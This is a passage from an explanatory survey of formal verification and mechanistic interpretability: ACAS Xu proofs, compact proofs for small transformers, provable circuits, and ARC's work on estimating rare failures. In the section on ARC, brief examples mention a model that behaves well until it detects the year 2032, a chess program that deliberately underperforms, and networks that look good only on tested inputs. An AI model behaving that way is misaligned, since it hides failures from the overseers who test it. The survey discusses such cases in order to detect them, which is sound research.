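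The properties checked for the sentence classifiers are still far from what people want. These classifiers have a serious application, since they deal with questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The verifier checks only the small network. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Verifiers refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. Some of these failures may never occur in use, because a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

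### What a proof leaves out

The ACAS Xu properties have gaps too. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second. None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide, since that depends on how both aircraft move after each advisory.

One remedy is to prove more properties. The 2026 competition included 50 new monotonicity problems, which ask whether an output of an ACAS Xu network changes in a consistent direction as an input changes. Four tools refuted all 50. These violations may or may not endanger an aircraft, but they show that checking the original ten properties had not revealed all of the networks' unexpected behavior.

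Another approach is to include the aircraft in the proof. Sasaki's *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* reports on a sister competition in which tools check a network together with the system it controls. Such a proof is closer to the requirement people care about, but it also depends on a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves. ACAS Xu is an easy case for this, because physics describes flight well and the lookup table provides a reference for the right advice. Specifying safety for a system that acts in the open world is much harder.

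Verification algorithms usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network. If two advisories are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen.

Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so "proved" in the table above is a little too strong. Three later tools settled all the ACAS Xu problems without a recorded error, which is reassuring, but they share some techniques, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately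 written programs can fail on the same inputs.

The competition has had trouble with rounding as well. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly overstepped the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing this. Verifiers can narrow the gap further by accounting for rounding, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, or by proving that the right advisory's margin over the others exceeds any possible rounding error. The proof must still match the hardware and software that will run the network.

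A broader objection, from the theory of computation, is that verifying an AI system may be impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to all non-trivial questions about what programs compute.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, including those that can run forever. An ACAS Xu network always stops after a fixed number of operations. It has a finite number of on-off patterns, and for each one the simplex method can decide in finite time whether a permitted input breaks the property. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex, with exact arithmetic, always finishes with the right answer, so the obstacle to checking these networks is computing time rather than undecidability.

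The same reply covers one pass through a language model on a text of limited length, but not automatically a system that can keep feeding its output back in and calling other software indefinitely. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem finite again if the other software is also finite, but the problem is then far larger than any that verifiers now handle.

### What aviation regulators accept

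Regulators have not settled how much weight to give a proof about a neural network. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have issued initial guidance on what they will require to certify AI-based systems. EASA wants numerical bounds on how well a network performs on data outside its training set, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the network is stable and robust under all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones.

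The paper argues that testing alone cannot meet these objectives. A proof helps most directly with the formal specification. Robustness under all conditions is harder to prove because, according to the paper, Reluplex is practical only for limited regions of input, not for showing that a network agrees with the intended policy everywhere. Under this guidance, a proof is one of several pieces of evidence that a manufacturer would have to supply.

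The industry is also preparing for this with less critical systems. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods in 2023, and Collins has contributed to VNN-COMP networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components and have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems on these networks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

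## A small transformer whose human explanation became a proof

Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks without explaining them, but Reluplex had to split the problem into many cases. Someone who understands how a network works might be able to skip most of those cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on one of the simplest transformers that can perform a task, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how the transformer solves its task and used the explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input.

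### What people found in the model

The model reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no block of ordinary neurons, and about 8,300 weights. There are 64^4 possible lists, or roughly 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies give the right answer for 99.92% of the lists.

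The model outputs a score for each of the 64 numbers, and its answer is the number with the highest score. Most of the score comes from the attention head, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the four positions. A direct path around the head adds a small contribution from the last number in the list.

According to the researchers' explanation, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 50, 49, 20, 3, the 50 therefore gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the head mostly copies the 50. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this matters only when a list contains nothing larger, which is true of about one list in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on the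 attention weights, average accuracy stayed practically the same. They worked out this explanation on one copy and then confirmed with measurements that it also describes the other 150.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

An explanation can use words like "hardly" and "nearly", but a proof has to account for whatever they leave out. Each of the researchers' proofs combines a computer program that calculates a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation therefore can't lead to a false guarantee. It only makes the number lower, and if the number gets close to zero, the researchers call the bound vacuous, because accuracy can't be below 0% anyway. The mathematical argument is on paper, so human error remains possible.

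They measure the length of a proof by the amount of computing the program needs. The longest proof runs the model on every list. In AXRP's *40* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Gross said that this takes about a minute for lists of four. Lists of twenty would require about 10^36 cases, too many for any computer to run.

One saving comes from the way attention takes averages. Let m be the largest number in a list, q the last number, and a and b the other two. Pick any wrong answer. The model prefers m to it if m has the higher score. The attention weights share a positive denominator, and multiplying it out turns the difference between the two scores into a sum with one term for each number in the list:

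f(m) + f(a) + f(b) + f(q).

The model prefers m if this sum is positive. (The function f also depends on q and on the wrong answer, but both stay fixed here, and the effect of order is set aside for the moment.) The sum is the average of two others,

f(m) + 2f(a) + f(q) and f(m) + 2f(b) + f(q),

which belong to the lists where a or b appears twice. If the model gets both of those lists right, it must get the original one right too. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Ignoring order, there are around 180,000 of these. To cover order as well, the program assumes the least favourable arrangement each time. It also calculates tables of scores once and reuses them, which saves far more work.

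### Assuming the worst about everything unexplained

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means deleting the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, or replacing their output with an average. If the model still works, those parts probably didn't matter much on the inputs tested, but they could still cause errors on others. To rule that out without trying every input, the program has to give each unexplained part the most harmful value it could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

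In the list 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight, and the three 49s share the other 47%. With average values for the weights, the head scores 50 ahead of 49 by only about 1.5 points, and the direct path adds scores of around 2.5 points in size. A program that doesn't calculate the direct path's effect for this list has to assume that it favours 49 and count the list as a failure, even though the direct path may well favour 50 in the real model.

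A more detailed calculation gives a better bound and a longer proof. These are some of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried, with each strategy's average bound over the 151 copies.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic: check lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic: consider the numbers only two at a time | 2^21 | 0.702 |
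| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 0.349 |

The cubic proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It needs about four million times less computation than the full check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The computation grows only with the square of the list's length, so going from four numbers to twenty would take about 25 times as much.

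The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth of the computation of the previous proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is a quarter lower. It saves work by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately. Like interval tracking in a verifier, this ignores that the parts can depend on the same variable, so their worst cases may be unable to occur together. The researchers correct for this by moving most of the dependence on the shared variable into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases, which doubles the bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

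The cubic proof shows that the model fails on at most 4.7% of lists, a limit nearly 60 times its true failure rate. Running the model on 63 random lists without seeing a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence, and a fair sample is easy to draw because the lists are equally likely by definition. For this model, a proof takes much more effort than sampling, but it gives certainty. Gross told AXRP that the same approach could cover rare but important inputs if the program gave them more weight, though the bounds might get much worse.

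He also said that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and gradually became a way to grade explanations. An accurate and complete explanation should allow a short proof with a tight bound. In the list model, nobody managed to shorten the part of the proof that covers copying. The head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 internal dimensions, and the researchers could not explain how, so their program had to calculate the whole table of 64 by 64 scores.

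### How small errors compound

The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. The product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of each number matters. Simplifying each table before multiplying could save more work, and the error in each table is also small. But the bound on accuracy must then allow for those errors combining in the most harmful way, which makes it too weak to guarantee anything.

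The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* give an example involving a product of four tables. The quantity that the researchers needed to limit was about 1.8, but when they bounded it step by step instead of multiplying out the tables, they got an upper bound of about 97.

In the actual network, most of these errors cancel. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically total about 0.1, but in the worst case they total 1. Using the smaller figure in a proof requires showing that the errors in this network cancel, which may take as much work as computing everything exactly. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

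More layers should make this worse, because each layer can enlarge the errors that reach it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper that lists Gross as a contact, gives the basic inequality:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Suppose that K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the bound is about 10, and after thirty it is over ten million. The real error might have hardly grown at all.

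Gross was fairly optimistic in the interview. He had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he described projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. An alternative is to give up certainty and estimate the typical error instead of the worst one. Researchers have tried this on tiny networks too.

### Explaining networks that do arithmetic

The model of four numbers has no ordinary neurons, but in most transformers the blocks of neurons hold a large share of the weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and roughly 200,000 weights. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, like a clock with 59 hours. Other researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles and that the neurons double an angle. But they had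 established the doubling by running every input and hadn't explained how the neurons do it.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, whose exact value is the quantity the model needs. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the areas of the rectangles add up to an estimate of the integral. The researchers could therefore calculate an upper limit on the error from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running the model on any pair of numbers.

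The true error is between 3% and 5% across the four frequencies, while the proved limits are between 48% and 70%. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as meaningful, which is a generous standard. The gap exists partly because a stretch with too many rectangles often lies next to a stretch with too few. The two errors partly cancel, but the researchers didn't know how to calculate this with little computation. The limits also cover only one component and don't establish that the model's answers are right. Running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers does establish this, and it gets every one right.

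*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the accuracy of whole networks. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network reads two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to name which of the 120 results from doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work, so proofs could help judge between them.

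Wu and colleagues' own explanation draws on both. They noticed that the weights contain small sets of arrows that the rearrangements only shuffle among themselves. If a network followed this pattern exactly, its symmetry would make every pair of inputs equivalent, and one run would show whether it got them all right. The program constructs this ideal network and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the right answer's lead is greater than that limit, the real network must be right.

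The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input. For about half of the 100 networks, the bound was zero. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. Some had an incomplete set of arrows, for example. The researchers had not realised this gap existed until the proofs failed.

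An explanation from one of the earlier teams gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks. Although a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a bad one doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, since there may be a better proof that nobody has found. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they translated this explanation into a program, and that its observations about individual neurons are correct. But its original supporters had tested it by intervening on the network's internals, and when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where the explanation could not hold, the results still seemed to support it.

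The saving of a second and a half does not account for the months people spend on the explanation. Gross and his collaborators deliberately count only the time to check a proof, not the time to find it. This makes sense for grading explanations, but anyone using the method to certify a system would have to spend time on both.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A verifier can also check an explanation that somebody has already proposed. To find a circuit, researchers usually switch off parts of a network and keep the smallest part that still gives similar outputs on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) asked whether such circuits also match the network on inputs just outside the sample.

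They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two sets of outputs never differ by more than a set amount, for any small change to the given images. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The parts are single neurons in the digit network and, in the others, filters, which are small pattern detectors applied all over an image.

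| Images | Sampled circuits that held up | Average parts, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 13 and 16 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 47% | 16 and 19 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 29 and 30 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Runway views for aircraft | 10% | 6 and 7 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

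More than half of the sampled circuits stopped matching their network somewhere close to the images that had produced them. The proved circuits always match there, because the algorithm accepts only circuits that do. They are hardly larger, so a few extra parts would have prevented the failures. This should worry anyone who relies on circuits found by sampling, at least in vision networks.

An algorithm that removes parts one by one can also stop too early. If two parts of a circuit cancel each other exactly, removing either one alone breaks the circuit, so the algorithm keeps both even though it could have removed the pair. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the circuit must also match the network under a wide enough range of settings for the parts outside it.

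Their guarantees are narrower than those for the list model, since they cover only inputs close to particular images rather than all inputs. The proof shows that the circuit agrees with the full network, so if the full network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will too. The proof also doesn't require anyone to understand the circuit. A list of 30 filters is easier to study than the whole network, but it doesn't explain how the circuit works.

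### The largest models so far

Writing a new proof by hand for each large model would never be practical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to automate the process with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on all layers of a model at once. Its features replace the human explanation. The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories.

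The errors are too large to give any useful bound for the full model, but the researchers got non-vacuous bounds within single blocks of neurons. They found that much of the error comes from several features acting together on the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* presents the automated proof as a plan for later work.

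Other recent projects have instead made narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a short symbolic program exactly describes a small circuit on a stated set of inputs. If the circuit is too hard to encode, researchers can replace it with the program, but the result is a different model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) certifies that an attention pattern found on one input persists when that input changes slightly. It still names the work on finding the largest of several numbers as the closest earlier attempt at a formal treatment. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both compact proofs and provable circuits as limited to small models for now.

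The largest model in this line of work for which a human explanation led to a non-vacuous bound is Yip and colleagues' addition model, which has 200,000 weights. That bound covers only the model's neurons. The largest models with such a bound on the accuracy of the whole model have a single layer, such as the one that finds the largest of four numbers. In most of these cases, a computer could have checked every input within minutes. The exceptions are models that take longer lists. Gross and colleagues tested their method on another 604 models with lists of various lengths, and they could feasibly run every input only for lists of up to four numbers.

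Verifiers that use no human explanation have proved or disproved properties of VGG-16, which is nearly 700 times larger than the adding model. But those properties concern small changes to particular images, while the proofs about lists and rearrangements cover every possible input.

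## Tiny networks that are still hard to explain fully

Gross and colleagues' proofs assume the worst about every part of a network that nobody has explained, which is why their bounds are so loose. One could instead estimate from the weights how often a network fails, without a guarantee. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks on which to practise this.

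ARC trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters, but failed to understand it as well.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a network means deriving an estimate of its performance from its weights, which ARC calls a mechanistic estimate. Sampling infers overall accuracy from examples, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to follow from how the network is built. A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. For example, if a network picks one of ten positions, "10% accurate" counts as a mechanistic estimate, even though it can be made without looking at the weights.

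ARC grades these estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether they have a smaller average squared error than sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks because it takes so little computing. Running the 432-parameter network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand random lists take about three million, which a laptop does in an instant. The resulting estimate has a typical error of only 0.7 percentage points.

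The other test, surprise accounting, adds up coincidences in bits. An outcome with a one-in-two chance carries one bit of surprise, and an outcome with a chance of 1 in 2^11 carries 11. If a network's weights could have been anything, it is very surprising that it nearly always gives the right answer. An explanation should remove that surprise, but it may rely on coincidences of its own, such as two weights that happen to be almost equal. ARC therefore adds the surprise inside the explanation to whatever surprise is left over. For a "full understanding", the total must be no more than the amount of selection that went into choosing the network, also in bits. (Picking the best of 2^40 random networks would be about 40 bits of selection.)

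### Ten parameters

The smallest network ARC works through reads two numbers, a and then b, and must output the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. It is recurrent, meaning it takes in one number at a time and updates the same two neurons with the same weights at each step. Two weights bring in the new number, four carry over the neurons' previous values, and four turn the final values into a score for each position.

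ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), and the difference between these is a. The second step uses that difference to compare the two numbers, so the neurons end up with

ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b).

The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If a is 3 and b is 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly points to the first position.

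The trained network is nearly the same. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first always has the form

p × a − q × b,

where p and q are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. On a graph with a and b as its axes, the on-off patterns divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Four of them lie entirely on one side of the line a = b, and there the researchers could show from the weights that the answer is always right. The line runs through the other two wedges. The network would be perfect there if p equalled q, but they differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. It therefore switches its answer along a line that is tilted very slightly away from a = b.

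The network fails on the slivers between those two lines. Changing the slope of a 45-degree line by 1/2,048 turns it by about half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian, and there is one sliver on each side of the origin. ARC draws both numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is then the slivers' share of a full circle:

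(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The explanation relies on these checks:

| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four carry-over weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
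| Whether p or q is larger in each of the four easy wedges | 4 bits |
| That p and q agree to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Almost no surprise is left over, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the selection done by training, which probably had to push p and q together. That judgment is the weak point of this test, because nobody has measured how many bits of selection training did. The only firm upper limit ARC gives is the space the weights take up, which would be 320 bits for ten weights of 32 bits each.

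### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network reads three numbers, has four neurons, and is right 98.5% of the time. Analyzing its wedges one by one would have been too wasteful to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several at once. They made two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of compute, and roughly matched sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than the smaller one, but they understood it well enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

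The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns. Even if most never occur, too many remain to check one by one. The researchers looked for features instead, and found five neurons that depend almost entirely on one another and on the incoming numbers. The last column of the table gives these five neurons' values, according to the explanation, after the network reads 3, 5 and 1.

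| Neuron | What it approximately holds | After 3, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 4 |
| 6 | The same, but leaving out the number just before the latest | 2 |
| 1 | The same, but leaving out the number two before the latest | 4 |

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the maximum so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of their old values, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(new number − that sum), which is zero unless the new number is a record. (If every number so far is negative, the maximum counts as zero.) Neurons 6 and 1 give the maximum without one particular number. Neuron 6 holds 2, and adding back the latest number, 1, gives 3. So without the 5, the largest number is 3, the second-largest in the list.

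The researchers then designed a network by hand that calculates such a maximum for each of the ten positions. It is right 99% of the time but needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it must work at least partly differently. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and nobody has matched them to parts of the handmade network.

The description of the five neurons is also only approximate, and its errors matter more for the later neurons, which build on the earlier ones. It covers what the network does when it works. How often the network fails probably depends on small deviations that the description leaves out, so the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

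### Attempts to meet the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be close by luck, so a method has to do well on average, either over copies of the network with random noise added to their weights or over networks trained from different starting points. For most of its larger networks, ARC says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

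Several readers tried in the comments on the announcement. One found a simple formula that closely fits the values of four neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Keane made the longest attempt. He found that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the largest two is set to zero. He also worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large number arrives. With that pattern fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear. When ARC asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, he posted further analysis but was not sure it was what ARC wanted. ARC had pointed out that correlations would have to be deduced from the weights, not observed by running the network.

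Later in 2026, another reader claimed success in the comments on Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, which announced Paul Christiano's return as ARC's executive director. According to the reader's summary, which an AI model wrote, a program computed the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, and sampling gave the same figure. Outsiders cannot check the code because it is in a private repository. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because sampling error should make the two figures differ in the sixth decimal place unless the sample contained tens of billions of lists. The figures would match exactly if the program had counted mistakes on the same lists as the sampler.

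Christiano wrote in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone for us". By autumn 2026, ARC's list of posts had no announcement that anyone had met the challenge.

### The bet behind the small networks

ARC's larger project rests on a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states it roughly as follows. For every type of network there is a mechanistic method that estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing, provided that someone supplies a suitable explanation of the network. In symbols, if the method may use as much computing as 1/ε² runs, its squared error must be no larger than

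ε² × (variance of the network's output),

which is the error that sampling would have. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. To stop it from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition here, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example of what it rules out. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the cases it has checked, so if there are 2^n possible inputs, its estimate is 100/2^n, which is practically zero for large n. The estimate can be higher only if there is a structural reason for the network to behave the same way on the other inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's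 Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, connects this rule with deception, because a network might behave well on every input people try for reasons that do not apply to the rest.

ARC argues that an estimator that uses explanations can keep up with sampling because patterns have causes. For example, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might output a 1 in 49% of cases when a rough analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the cause is that several parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit. If the cause is that only ten of the inputs matter, and their 1,024 combinations happen to produce slightly uneven results, the explanation can identify those ten and the estimator can check the combinations.

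Christiano thinks it very likely that all computations have good explanations in this sense, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every regularity they found. ARC is also betting that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

ARC expects these explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible, with an algorithm reading them instead of people. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. The estimator would never report that the program is not trying, but it would predict fewer wins from those positions. People would have to trust the estimator, much as they have to trust a verifier.

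### Networks with random weights

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of ordinary neurons. Their method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs.

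A single neuron shows why calculating an average output can take less computation than estimating it by sampling. If the neuron's input has a standard normal distribution and it applies ReLU, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need around 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001. No such formula exists for a whole network, so the method passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary starts with the average of each neuron and can add how pairs of neurons vary together, then triples, and so on. Statisticians call these quantities cumulants. A short summary loses little information in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, and such totals are close to normally distributed.

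With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers proved that for any fixed depth their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers only neurons that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU. They compared the methods by counting arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is smaller for now, because minor steps in their software take up most of that time.

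Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the contributions to a neuron may no longer be nearly independent. The researchers say their method has good guarantees only for random networks. They suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for later work. ARC reported in 2025 that it had made substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

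The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd have since launched a contest based on random MLPs. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 2, whose deadline is 17 October 2026, uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers chose random networks as a starting point. The eventual goal is white-box methods for trained networks, which AIcrowd describes as "remarkably hard".

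Entrants can beat plain sampling without explaining how the network works. In Phase 1, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported an error 4.2 times smaller than the sampling baseline's. The entry runs every network on the same set of inputs, chosen for their geometry. This is a clever way to choose tests, but it might not help find a fault hidden in the weights.

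### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The main use that ARC has in mind is to estimate the probability of failures that testing would never find. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, and that each is true of one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Seeing one case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knew from the network's structure that there were three independent conditions could measure each separately with about three million runs in total.

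This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one cause could trigger all three, the true probability might be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs showed that such an assumption can be badly wrong. ARC's researchers accept that arguments like this sometimes fail. They hold that when one does, there is a better explanation that would correct the estimate, but someone has to find that explanation before relying on the number.

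A failure this rare can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. To expose this by testing, people would have to forge documents from 2032 that were convincing enough to trigger the failure. With a good estimator of the failure's probability, they could instead generate documents with random details, such as the name of the president, and only a tiny fraction would have to be convincing. The estimate would rise above zero even if nobody ever produced a convincing one. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

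Hilton and his colleague Gabriel Wu tested several methods on small language models with one to four layers. They chose words that the models would rank first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and gave each method about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. A white-box method that recombined pieces of the models' last internal layer did better than plain sampling. Black-box methods that steered the sampling towards inputs that made the chosen word more likely did better still. Hilton notes that the boundary between white-box and black-box methods is blurred, since these black-box methods also used gradients, which are calculated from the weights.

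The newer method for random MLPs has clearer success with rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues had networks with four hidden layers output 1 if a value exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often they output 1. With about as much computing as running a network 5,700 times, the method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. With the same computing, sampling does worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700. The method did better than sampling and the other methods they tried until the probability fell to roughly one in 50 million.

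### What is still missing

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that before ARC could apply any of this to a powerful AI system, it would need estimators for many more kinds of network, and a way to detect structure in trained networks and pass it on to the estimator. It adds that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of detecting structure and passing it on, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

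ARC would also need to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula. The proposed answer is to learn about the inputs by sampling while still reasoning mechanistically about the model. Training may have shaped the model to look good to people, but the inputs have not been shaped that way unless someone has tampered with the data. ARC has spent little time on this problem. The estimator also needs an exact definition of the outcomes to avoid or reward, and ARC has spent very little time on that recently.

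Cryptography also suggests that a finished network's workings could be hidden from any feasible inspection of its weights. ARC proposes to address this by following the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take no more computing than the training itself, so the total would at most double. The developer, or someone else with access to the training run, would have to do this, because an outside auditor given only the finished weights would have no such record.

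Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

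## Language models trained to have readable circuits

ARC's researchers trained their small networks only to give correct answers, then tried to explain the results. An alternative is to constrain training so that the network is easier to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

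### Rudin's argument

Rudin objected to training an opaque model and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if it matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, she wanted people to use a readable model from the start.

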